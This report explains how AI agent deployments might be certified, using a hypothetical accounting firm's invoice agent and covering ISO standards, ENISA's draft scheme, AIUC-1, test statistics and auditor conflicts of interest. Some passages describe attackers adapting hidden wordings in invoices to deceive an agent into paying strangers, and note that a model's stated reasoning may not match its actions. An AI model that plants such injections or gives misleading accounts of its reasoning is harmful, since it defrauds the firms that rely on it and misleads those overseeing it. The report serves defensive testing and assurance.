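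ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. According to ISO (2025), it adds requirements on AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Auditors need specialised knowledge of areas such as data quality, transparency and risk, and must follow set rules for their assessments. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 when they assess a certifier. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and twelve more were applying. UKAS assessors were watching certifiers carry out audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

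A deployment provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably worked out who is responsible for its agents and what could go wrong. But the certificate doesn't show that the provider configured any particular agent well. The standard has no rule on how much an agent may pay or how soon its credentials should expire, and it lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable. Suppose the provider's procedure requires an engineer to review every agent's permissions before handover. An engineer finds that the accounting firm's agent runs on the finance manager's login, accepts this because the client is in a hurry, and signs the form. The provider has followed its procedure, and the signed form may satisfy an auditor.

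The client also needs to check which activities the certificate covers. A consultancy could seek certification for the AI tools its own staff use but not for its work for clients, and still display much the same logo on its website.

ISO/IEC 42006 is even less directly about the agent, because it covers the certifier's competence. UKAS checks the certifier and the certifier checks the provider's management, but neither has to test whether the agent's control page can be opened from outside.

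Buyers can also read too much into certificates that do involve testing a product. According to *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), a security certificate shows which version and configuration someone evaluated, not whether the product is secure today. A management certificate provides even less information, since it names no agent or configuration.

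ISO/IEC 42006 could still be useful to a more practical scheme, because ISO says that schemes for certifying AI products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065 can incorporate it. A certifier of services could examine finished deployments as well as the provider's procedures.

### The EU's draft scheme for managed security services

The closest official model for such a scheme is the EU's draft certification scheme for managed security services, in which an outside firm handles part of a client's cyber security, such as responding to attacks. The European Commission asked ENISA in April 2025 to prepare the scheme, and ENISA published its first draft on 24 July 2026.

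ENISA's *Have your say on the certification of EU Managed Security Services* (2026) describes a scheme in two layers. Every certified firm must meet a common set of requirements in five areas:

- building security into the service and the platform it runs on
- managing deployment and the client's move to the new service
- keeping the service available and recovering from outages
- running the service from day to day
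- improving the service and keeping its technology up to date

The other layer consists of profiles, each with requirements for one kind of service. The draft has one profile so far, for incident response, and ENISA can add others.

Incident response is a practical place to start because the EU already has a group of firms that will need the certificate. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a pool of private firms that governments can call on in a large attack, and its members will need certification within two years of ENISA's scheme taking effect. Card payment installers mostly ignored their certification programme until Visa made it compulsory, and the UK's Cyber Advisor scheme has struggled to find candidates. ENISA's scheme should avoid a similarly slow start, at least among firms that want to stay in the reserve.

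Certificates come at three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. Under the Cybersecurity Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*, the level should match the risk of the service's intended use, judged by how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do. The common requirements are the same at all three levels, so the differences have to come from the profile and from how thoroughly the assessor examines the service. A basic evaluation under the Act may involve little more than reviewing technical documents, while a high one includes penetration testing, in which the assessor attacks the system as a skilled intruder would.

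The Act also ties the levels to the attacker's skill and resources. A firm at the substantial level should withstand attackers with limited skills and resources, and only the high level assumes attackers with significant skills and resources. That distinction made more sense when skill was expensive. AISI's network test suggests that an attacker with little money or training may soon be able to get much of that skill by paying to use an AI model. A scheme for agents would therefore probably need to test firms with some real attacks at the lower levels too.

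Certifiers cannot use the EUMSS scheme until the Commission adopts a final version. ENISA's *Draft candidate EUMSS Scheme v1.1 for Public Review* (2026) invited comments until 13 September, and ENISA does not appear to have published a revised version since.

Even the finished scheme probably wouldn't cover a firm that installs an agent that handles invoices, because that firm sells automation rather than security. But the legal limits may change. Agence Europe reports that a proposed new framework would let the EU certify "entities" as well as products and services, which might allow it to certify deployment providers as firms.

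### What an agent-deployment profile would add

ENISA's two layers would suit agent deployment well because a deployment provider has many of the same duties as any other IT firm, such as having reliable staff, secure systems and a plan for outages. A profile would only have to add the requirements specific to agents. The table keeps ENISA's five areas, but its requirements and evidence are hypothetical.

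| Area | What the profile might require | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Service and platform design | Every agent has its own account, and the provider's standard template blocks payments until the client allows them | Install the template in a test system and try to make a payment |
| Deployment and transition | The client's staff explain their rules, the client approves a permission table, and the provider closes or narrows its own access at handover | Compare the table with the actual permissions in the client's bank and ledger |
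| Availability and continuity | The client can stop the agent and carry on by hand | Ask the named owner to switch it off, without help |
| Operational service | A named person reads security advisories and installs tested fixes within an agreed time | Pick ten recent advisories and trace what happened to each |
| Improvement and maintenance | The provider repeats its tests after each model change and applies lessons from one client's failure to the others | Find the last failed test and see whether other clients got the repair |

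Most of these checks compare a document with a system or a person's behaviour. Under the accounting firm's permission table, the agent may draft payments of up to £2,000. If the bank's settings allow £20,000, the auditor has found a fault that a review of the paperwork would have missed.

The assurance level could depend on what the provider's agents are allowed to do. An agent that sorts a small firm's incoming email might need only the basic level if it can't reply or delete anything. The accounting firm's agent, which can draft £10,000 of payments a day but can't release them, might need the substantial level. An agent that moves money at a bank without a person's approval would need the high level. A provider that serves all three clients would need the high level for the bank's work, and its certificate should list the kinds of deployment covered.

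The auditor can't inspect every deployment, so the reliability of an audit depends heavily on how many deployments it covers and who chooses them. Suppose a provider has 60 deployments and six have a serious configuration mistake. An auditor who picks five at random has a 58% chance of missing all six. With 20, the chance falls to about 8%. If the provider picks the sample, even 20 may prove nothing, because the provider can choose its best work. A client should therefore ask how the sample was chosen as well as whether the firm passed.

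Auditing a large sample of deployments requires many clients to cooperate, since the agents run in their systems and handle their data. Providers could include the auditor's right to inspect in their contracts from the start. Clients may have good reasons to refuse, such as confidentiality duties to their own customers, but if a provider's most sensitive clients always refuse, its certificate would be based on its easiest work.

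### A badge for one named service

A new British scheme, which the NCSC announced on 2 December 2026, shows how small firms might use a service certificate. Buyers should be able to use the scheme later that month. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* explains that the scheme certifies one named IT service rather than the whole provider or its customers. The certificate shows that the service supports the controls in Cyber Essentials.

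To enter, a provider must hold Cyber Essentials Plus, which involves an independent technical audit of its own systems. It then completes a verified self-assessment, and an auditor observes how the service applies the controls in practice. The provider must also tell customers in writing what the service leaves out and what they still have to do themselves. This disclosure would be valuable for agents, because the accounting firm might otherwise assume that its provider reads security advisories when the contract covers only installation.

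KBY Technologies points out that if a certificate names a specific service, a provider could earn it for its most expensive package and sell a client the cheaper one. An agent provider could likewise earn the certificate for a careful deployment and sell a quick installation, so the certificate would need to describe the service in terms that a finance manager could recognise on an invoice.

The NCSC tested the questions, the audit method and the pass criteria with 28 providers between January and March. Chris Ensor, a deputy director at the NCSC, said in November that about 20 smaller providers had been through the process and that larger ones had shown less interest. He told buyers that "if you demand it of your providers, then they will have to follow". A large public body can make that demand, but a 40-person accounting firm has much less influence over its IT provider. The smaller firm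 may still benefit if bigger customers ask first.

### Why the UK started with people

The UK government has also looked at how to certify firms in the AI industry, and for now it has decided to concentrate on individuals. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance, which means measuring and checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, so it applies more directly to people who might inspect an agent than to those who install one. The government counted 524 companies in this market, which was worth just over £1 billion in 2024, but said the quality of what they sold was unclear. Some AI assurance certificates already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

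The government compared three remedies: supporting certification or registration of individual professionals, certifying the processes firms use (such as a test for bias), and relying on accreditation of the firms themselves.

Professional certification seemed the most promising option in the near term. It could help customers recognise skilled people, and existing professional bodies could help build it. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, was already calling for a register. But the government thought it too early to set up a regulated profession, because nobody had settled which skills it would need, and good training was scarce.

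It expressed more doubt about certifying processes. Firms often combine several methods to suit each client, so a certificate for one method may reveal little about the whole job. Best practice was also still changing, so a certificate might falsely suggest agreement and make methods harder to update. Cost was another concern. A 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, found that approval took an average of six months to a year and that many firms stayed out because of the price.

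Accrediting the firms was difficult because their services varied too much for one set of requirements and there were few standards to accredit them against. The government thought certifying firms' management systems might be the most feasible step in the near term, and noted that UKAS was already running a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001.

These reasons apply only in part to deployment providers. A six-month approval would be a problem for an agent whose software changes every week, so a certificate should cover how the provider handles changes rather than one fixed set-up. The objection that every job is different is weaker. An invoice agent and a customer service agent need different permissions, but both need their own accounts and a control page that strangers can't open. A short profile limited to such points wouldn't imply that experts agree on everything else.

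One clear advantage of certifying people first is that any later scheme for certifying firms would have competent auditors to draw on. If certifiers began inspecting deployment providers now, many would send auditors who know information security well but have never tested whether an agent can be deceived, for example by a fake invoice.

Progress on certification has been slow. In 2026 the government set up a consortium, led by BCS, of standards bodies, researchers and independent experts. Its members include UKAS and BSI, the national standards body. The consortium has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance firms need from the companies they assess. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that by late September all three were still under way and the sector had no professional body. Certification is supposed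 to follow this work, probably starting with AI auditors, so certified auditors seem unlikely before late 2027.

The map of information needs may be the most useful part for agents. The government found that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, because companies worry about confidentiality or don't keep proper records. An auditor of a deployed agent would want its instructions, permissions, logs and test results. If the consortium listed these as normal requests, a provider would have to justify refusing them.

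### Trying out a profile before anyone issues certificates

A scheme owner can find out which requirements work before the market matures. The UK roadmap describes a pilot that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began in February 2025, which paired assurance firms with organisations deploying generative AI to learn from real tests which practices should become norms. A similar pilot for deployment providers could test requirements in the five areas above. If auditors found that nearly every provider passed a requirement, or that two auditors often disagreed about it, the scheme owner could drop or rewrite it before it kept anyone from being certified.

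The pilot should include very small providers, because fixed costs fall hardest on them. Suppose an audit costs £3,000 for the visit and £300 for each deployment inspected. A firm with 60 deployments, 20 of them inspected, would pay £9,000, or £150 per client. A specialist with six deployments, all inspected, would pay £4,800, or £800 per client. That is a noticeable addition to a £12,000 job and would be impossible to recover on a simple one. Remote audits would reduce the difference, as would a shared visit for several small firms in the same town. A scheme that made no allowance for the difference would tend to certify large consultancies and leave out the specialists that a 40-person firm can hire.

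## Testing and certifying a deployed agent

Even a well-run provider can make a mistake on one deployment, and an auditor who inspects 20 of its 60 deployments may not see the one at the accounting firm. The firm may therefore want a certificate for its own agent.

That certificate would have to cover one specific configuration, including the model version and the permissions. The provider hardened the firm's agent without changing the product or model it used, so a certificate that named only those would have applied even when the agent could still pay strangers.

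The certificate should also state the agent's purpose, because the same settings can suit one job and not another. An agent that reads a mailbox and answers questions might be fine for a shop whose customers ask about opening hours, but the same agent at a law firm could disclose one client's affairs to another.

### When a vendor's certificate falls short

AIUC-1, the private standard for agents, applies to one identified system at a time. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), explained why in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 reply to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It argues that a supplier's certificates can help a bank choose a product but can't show that the bank has configured it properly. AIUC acknowledges that it earns money from certifying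 agents, but its argument is consistent with experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Voroshilov, in which a different harness or vaguer instructions made the same model much less safe.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, shows how large the gap can be between a certified platform and the agents customers run on it. The company holds an AIUC-1 certificate, and its platform powers more than three million agents, but each customer gives its agents their own instructions and connections. ElevenLabs tells customers that agents on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to a certificate of their own. One customer, guided by ElevenLabs' engineers, took four weeks to get a certificate for an agent that answers property enquiries.

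A client whose vendor holds a certificate should ask which agent, model version, tools and data the certificate covers. It should also ask for a list of what the vendor secures and what the client must secure. AIUC-1 treats that list as optional, so a vendor certified under it may not have one.

### How AIUC-1 works

The release of AIUC-1 dated 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. (The published list runs to 53, but AIUC has merged two of them into others.)

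| Domain | Requirements | One that matters to the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to the data its task needs |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls, such as a payment to a stranger |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each important change |
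| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse of the agent for cyber attacks |

ElevenLabs explains that the controls an agent needs depend on what it can do. Some requirements are also optional. AIUC classes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, and a way for users to pause or stop the agent falls under an optional requirement. An agent could therefore earn a certificate without either safeguard, although the accounting firm relies on both.

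AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised. The organisation first chooses which agent to certify, normally starting with the riskiest if it has several. Sensiba, another audit firm, also reviews the system's architecture at this stage. A narrow scope makes the certificate easier to earn, so buyers should check that the scope includes the tools they will use.

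AIUC then compares the organisation's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the requirements, and helps it fill any gaps. AIUC also attacks the agent with realistic hostile inputs to look for false statements, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and other failures. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence, including live code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, so it helps prepare the same agent it tests and certifies.

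To check the rule on unsafe tool calls, an auditor at the accounting firm would look for a list of approved tools, the £2,000 limit on each draft payment, and records of the agent's past calls. Testers would then try to make the agent pay a stranger or open the payroll. AIUC advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did and treat the model's written account of its reasoning as unverified, because it may not match the steps the model took. This advice seems just as good for auditors.

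The certificate requires a full reassessment every twelve months and new tests at least every three months. Six of the requirements call for these tests, which cover hostile inputs, harmful or out-of-scope outputs, false statements, tool calls and any further risks the customer defines. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so an eleven-month-old certificate may predate three revisions. A buyer should ask for the latest test results as well as the certificate.

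Sensiba has gained provisional accreditation as an auditor, and BSI also offers the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Buyers can look up some certified products in a public registry. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a sales coaching product. AIUC's July filing gives no total for auditors or certified products, so it is hard to tell how widely the standard has spread.

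### What passing 5,835 tests would show

To earn its certificate, ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. It used the certificate to obtain insurance. The company takes the results as confirmation that the agents are robust, but it does not say how many tests they failed.

An agent that fails a fraction *p* of the time has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with passing every test is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

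The table applies this to the accounting firm, which handles about 2,400 invoices a year. In this hypothetical case, the firm's own agent had a perfect record on tests that closely resembled real invoices.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits | Wrong invoices a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 228 |
| 417 (ElevenLabs' average per category) | 0.7% | 17 |
| 5,835 (ElevenLabs' total) | 0.05% | 1 |

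The failure rate for all 5,835 tests is an average over 14 risk categories. An agent that failed 0.7% of the time in one category and never in the other 13 would also have an overall rate of 0.05%, if each category had the same number of tests. A client that worries mainly about leaked data should therefore look at the number of tests for leaks. If the client wants the upper limits on the failure rates in all 14 categories to hold at once with 95% confidence, each limit rises to about 1.4%.

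The results would still be useful if the agent failed a few tests. With five failures in 417 tests, for example, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.5%. ElevenLabs could help its customers more by publishing the failures in each category than by publishing the total number of tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but testers can reach a large total by rewording the same attacks. Suppose the 417 tests in a category were 20 attacks with about 21 wordings each, and an agent that resisted one wording of an attack always resisted the rest. There would then be only 20 independent tests, and the limit would be 14%.

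### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule can describe accidents, such as a misread amount, if the tests resemble ordinary work. It doesn't hold for attacks, because attackers choose what the agent reads. Suppose one hostile wording in 10,000 deceives the agent every time. The agent would have a 56% chance of passing 5,835 randomly chosen tests. An attacker who tried 30,000 wordings would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked, and could then put it in every invoice, so that the agent would fail on all of them.

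The attacker can buy a copy of a popular product and practise on that instead of on the accounting firm's agent, where the logs might reveal the attempts. Wording that works on the copy may also work against thousands of other clients, even if the product is certified.

Retesting every three months helps because testers can add attacks discovered since the last round. The certifier should also let testers study the agent's responses and adjust their attacks, as a criminal would, and should report how much time they had. If two skilled testers spent five days trying to steal money from the accounting firm and failed, the partners would learn more about their exposure to criminals than they would from a failure rate of 0.05%.

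### A precise claim about one deployment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for making a single claim, that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated four-part boundary. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the work. Hsu is a former acting head of a US bank regulator. The proposal is for financial institutions, but it fits the accounting firm's agent fairly well.

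| Part of the boundary | Choices | The accounting firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Five tiers, from 0 (suggestions only) to 4 (acts without a person's approval at the time) | Tier 2: carries out several steps, but a person approves every important action |
| Setting | The use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Supplier invoices at one small firm |
| Actions | Twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents | May read, analyse, draft and update internal records; may not send messages, move money or change permissions |
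| Controls | 55 controls in six layers | Expiring tokens, payment limits, a partner's approval, separate logs |

An agent's autonomy tier depends on how people behave as well as on its settings. If the approval records show that partners release every batch within seconds and never reject a draft, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent up to tier 3, even though the software still asks for approval. To check whether people are really reviewing the drafts, they suggest planting wrong ones, as the accounting firm could do with its partners. An agent's profile could therefore become inaccurate even if nobody changes the software.

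The evidence behind a profile has three possible levels. At the lowest, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the next, it runs the tests itself, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. Each of the profile's four parts gets its own level, and the profile as a whole gets the lowest of the four. This rule prevents an institution from using an independent test of its payment limits to make an unchecked claim about human approval look stronger.

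Some vendors host too many agents for anyone to examine each one closely. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own profile, covering only what no agent on it can do. For instance, a platform might make it technically impossible for its agents to move money. Each client's profile could then rely on that guarantee and focus on that client's settings. This would be clearer than telling customers that they are up to 75% of the way to a certificate. But if the platform's guarantee proved false, every profile that relied on it would become void at once.

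Hsu and colleagues published the proposal as a working draft in September 2026 and have not yet tried it on a live deployment. Its two examples, an agent that writes code and one that reviews alerts about possible money laundering, are invented. Their next step is to test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. If they don't, a bank could not compare profiles from different suppliers.

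### A pass mark before release

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a simulation gate, software that blocks an agent's release until it has passed enough simulated tasks. The gate would approve an agent that passed at least 95% of the tasks and reject one that passed fewer than 80%. An agent that scored in between would need a senior person's approval.

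A single pass mark can let a dangerous agent through. If the accounting firm's agent handled 96 test invoices correctly but tried to pay a stranger on four others, it would pass the gate. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting minimum conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In their money-laundering example, one attempt at a prohibited filing would be enough to withhold the profile.

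The number of tests also matters. Tuan and Sanyal's study used suites of 30 scenarios, so an agent that failed one would score 97% and earn approval, although its true failure rate could be as high as 15%.

The study examined how to write the tests, and the gate itself is still a design. Tuan and Sanyal asked a language model to write 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and health care, under American and Vietnamese rules. The scenarios covered 48% of 125 legal requirements when the model was given a structured description of an industry's rules and concepts, and 33% when it was given a set of imaginary users and situations to combine. The difference persisted when two other models wrote scenarios, bringing the total to 5,400.

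The structured description had no statistically reliable advantage in legal coverage over a plain request or the same material as loose text, and its scenarios were no better at exposing 25 faults that the researchers had planted in agents. The best method missed about half of the legal requirements, while the proposed certificate requires 95% coverage. No agent in the pilot reached the separate 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal describe both thresholds as illustrative. Tuan founded the company whose platform would run the gate, though the paper does report these unfavourable results.

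In one anecdote, an agent on trial at a Vietnamese bank processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test suite could cover sanctions law thoroughly and still miss this fault if all its imaginary customers had English names. Test writers therefore need to know about the client's customers as well as its legal duties.

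### Changes that should end a certificate

AIUC, like Hsu and colleagues, calls for a new assessment after changes such as a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or weaker controls. AIUC also lists new data sources, growth in the number of users and newly discovered attacks, so a certificate can go out of date even if the client changes nothing.

The accounting firm's certifier might apply such a list as follows.

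| Change | Example | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor moves the agent to a new version | Suspended until the agent passes the full set of tests |
| New tool | The agent gains the ability to send email | Void, because the agent could now leak what it reads |
| Wider permission | The limit on a draft payment rises from £2,000 to £20,000 | Void until the firm reviews its approvals and the agent passes new payment tests |
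| New data source | The agent starts reading the general enquiries mailbox | Suspended until the agent passes new prompt injection tests |
| Weaker control | Payments under £500 no longer need a partner's approval | Void |
| Security fix | The provider updates the harness | Still valid if the agent passes the usual 40 test invoices |
| Narrower permission | The limit on a draft payment falls to £1,000 | Still valid |

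Voiding the certificate after every change would be unworkable, because a firm that needed weeks to recertify after each security fix would be tempted not to install the fixes. AIUC therefore prefers targeted tests where an organisation can show that a change doesn't affect the rest of the system. That is hard to show for a new model, because the model influences everything the agent does.

Small changes can also add up. If the provider raised the payment limit by £500 a month, each increase would look minor, but the limit would reach £8,000 within a year. The certifier should therefore compare the current configuration with the one it certified, rather than with last month's.

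### Signed records of the configuration

These rules work only if someone notices the change. The accounting firm's staff might not notice that the vendor has replaced the model, and the provider might forget to tell the certifier about a new connector. A signed record of the configuration could reveal many such changes automatically.

At certification, a program would write the agent's settings to a file and compute the file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file changes. The certifier would sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the certifier had approved exactly those settings.

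Every night, a separate program would collect the current settings and compute the hash again. If someone had raised the payment limit to £20,000, the two hashes would differ, and the program could alert the finance manager and the certifier or suspend the agent. Separate hashes for the model, tools, permissions and data sources would show which part had changed, so the certifier could decide which tests to repeat. The file should record what each credential permits but leave out passwords and tokens.

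The program must read the payment limit from the bank and the list of tools from the running agent. Reading them from the provider's handover document would show only that nobody had edited the document. Which settings the program records matters just as much. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the industry rules behind the tests. Someone could raise the limit at the bank without changing any of these. Hsu and colleagues also count the tools, credentials, roles and hosting environment as part of a deployment's identity, so a record based on their list would be more likely to reveal the change.

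They would also link the agent's credential to its profile. When the agent connected, the bank could look up the profile to confirm which deployment was calling and what it was allowed to do, and could refuse the connection if the profile had lapsed. This would protect the accounting firm even if nobody read the nightly alert, but the bank would have to support these lookups.

Some changes would still go undetected. A model developer could alter a model without changing its name, and the client usually can't inspect the model. Running the same 40 test invoices every week would give some warning, though a subtle change might not affect the results. Someone with administrator access could raise the payment limit at noon and restore it before the nightly check, so the program should also read the bank's history of changes. Records of settings also wouldn't show whether the partners had stopped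 reading the drafts they approve.

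## Conflicts of interest in audits and certificates

A signed record can show that the accounting firm's agent has changed since certification, but not whether the agent deserved the certificate. The certifier makes that judgment, and the company under examination usually chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier that fails too many applicants may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

Conflicts of interest in auditing are much older than AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

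### Keeping advice apart from certification

A certifier that has advised a client has a second reason to pass it, because failing the client would mean criticising its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy on such systems to anyone. If a related company has advised a client, the certifier should wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. An auditor may tell a provider that its procedure for reviewing permissions is inadequate, but may not write a new one.

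ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products and services, fits a deployed agent more closely. It bars a certifier from installing or maintaining the products it certifies. Under that rule, the provider that hardened the accounting firm's agent could not also certify it. The provider could still sign a statement of its work and the test results. That statement would help the firm if it later claimed on a warranty, but the firm should treat it as the seller's own account.

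These rules bind only certifiers that seek accreditation or promise to follow them. Any other company could configure an agent and sell a certificate for it the same week.

### The case against AIUC's design

AIUC combines several roles that give it reasons to be lenient.

| AIUC's role | Possible reason for leniency |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | Easier requirements attract more applicants |
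| Helps applicants close gaps | A failed test would reflect badly on its own help |
| Tests the agent and issues the certificate | A company that fails may not come back |
| Authorises the auditors | An auditor who often disagreed with AIUC could fear losing the work |
| Sells insurance | A certificate makes it possible to sell a policy |

The help with gaps would probably count as consultancy under the ISO rules. Schellman says this help extends to operational practices, policies and technical implementation.

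Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", also decides what counts as one. He compares this to companies paying the agencies that rate their credit, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. This safeguard covers only part of the process. When Schellman (2026) announced the partnership, it described its job as collecting evidence, reporting and giving "certification guidance". An independent auditor can make the evidence more reliable, but AIUC still makes the final decision.

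None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. Combining the roles also has practical advantages, since the people who wrote a requirement should know how to test it.

### Would insured losses make AIUC careful?

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC because it also sells the insurance. This is a good answer to the comparison with credit ratings, because a rating agency did not have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed. But the strength of this answer depends on who bears the losses, how much they bear and how soon, and neither Zeltser's review nor Schellman's announcement gives those terms.

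Suppose AIUC would earn £20,000 by certifying a doubtful agent, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing an insured loss of £1 million. The expected loss is £50,000, so if AIUC carried all the risk, it would do better to refuse the certificate. But companies that sell insurance often pass most of the risk to a larger insurer. If AIUC kept only 10%, its expected loss would be £5,000, and it would expect to gain £15,000 by certifying the agent. In this example, refusing would make financial sense only if AIUC kept more than 40% of the risk.

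Some losses might cost AIUC nothing. A vendor could get the certificate without buying the insurance, or a client could suffer a loss that the vendor's policy doesn't cover.

AIUC also collects its fee now, while a claim may take years. A start-up that urgently needs customers might value £100 next year at about £71 today, a discount rate of 40%. At that rate, an expected loss of £50,000 in three years is worth about £18,000 today, so the £20,000 fee would look attractive even if AIUC carried the whole loss. A larger insurer behind the policies would probably discount future losses less, and could insist on strict tests if it checked them.

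AIUC could make its founders' argument much more convincing by publishing how much of each loss it bears, what proportion of certified agents it insures, and the insurance claims that follow.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

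Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement over two years. Their study covered 473 plants, and they randomly selected about half for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
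- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Where plants still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges rechecked these plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures were in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%.

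Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. This suggests that many of the people who filed false reports were capable of filing honest ones, which is encouraging for anyone designing a scheme for AI agents.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. An accurate audit of an AI agent may also achieve little unless a client, insurer or regulator is prepared to act on a bad result.

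The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked their work, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

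Rechecking an agent would be harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, because two skilled testers may find different ways to deceive the same agent, while two laboratories measuring the same gas should get similar results. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work best on facts that both testers can verify, such as whether the bank enforces the £2,000 limit.

### The seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

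A lenient certifier may also attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed privacy seals. Edelman judged the sites' safety using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor, which entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the sites' downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

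Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% failed the tests. Only 2.5% of the sites without one failed. A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

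TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. None of the 28 sites with its seal in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. A new certificate for agents could decline in the same way if respected companies build its reputation and weaker ones then take advantage of it.

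Replying to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if so, this doesn't show that the rest deserved the seal. A better objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor tested for different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of safety.

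A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, with three failures among 287 sites. Edelman credits its closer checks on applicants, but with so few failures, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 privacy seals, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Scanners that passed a flawed shop

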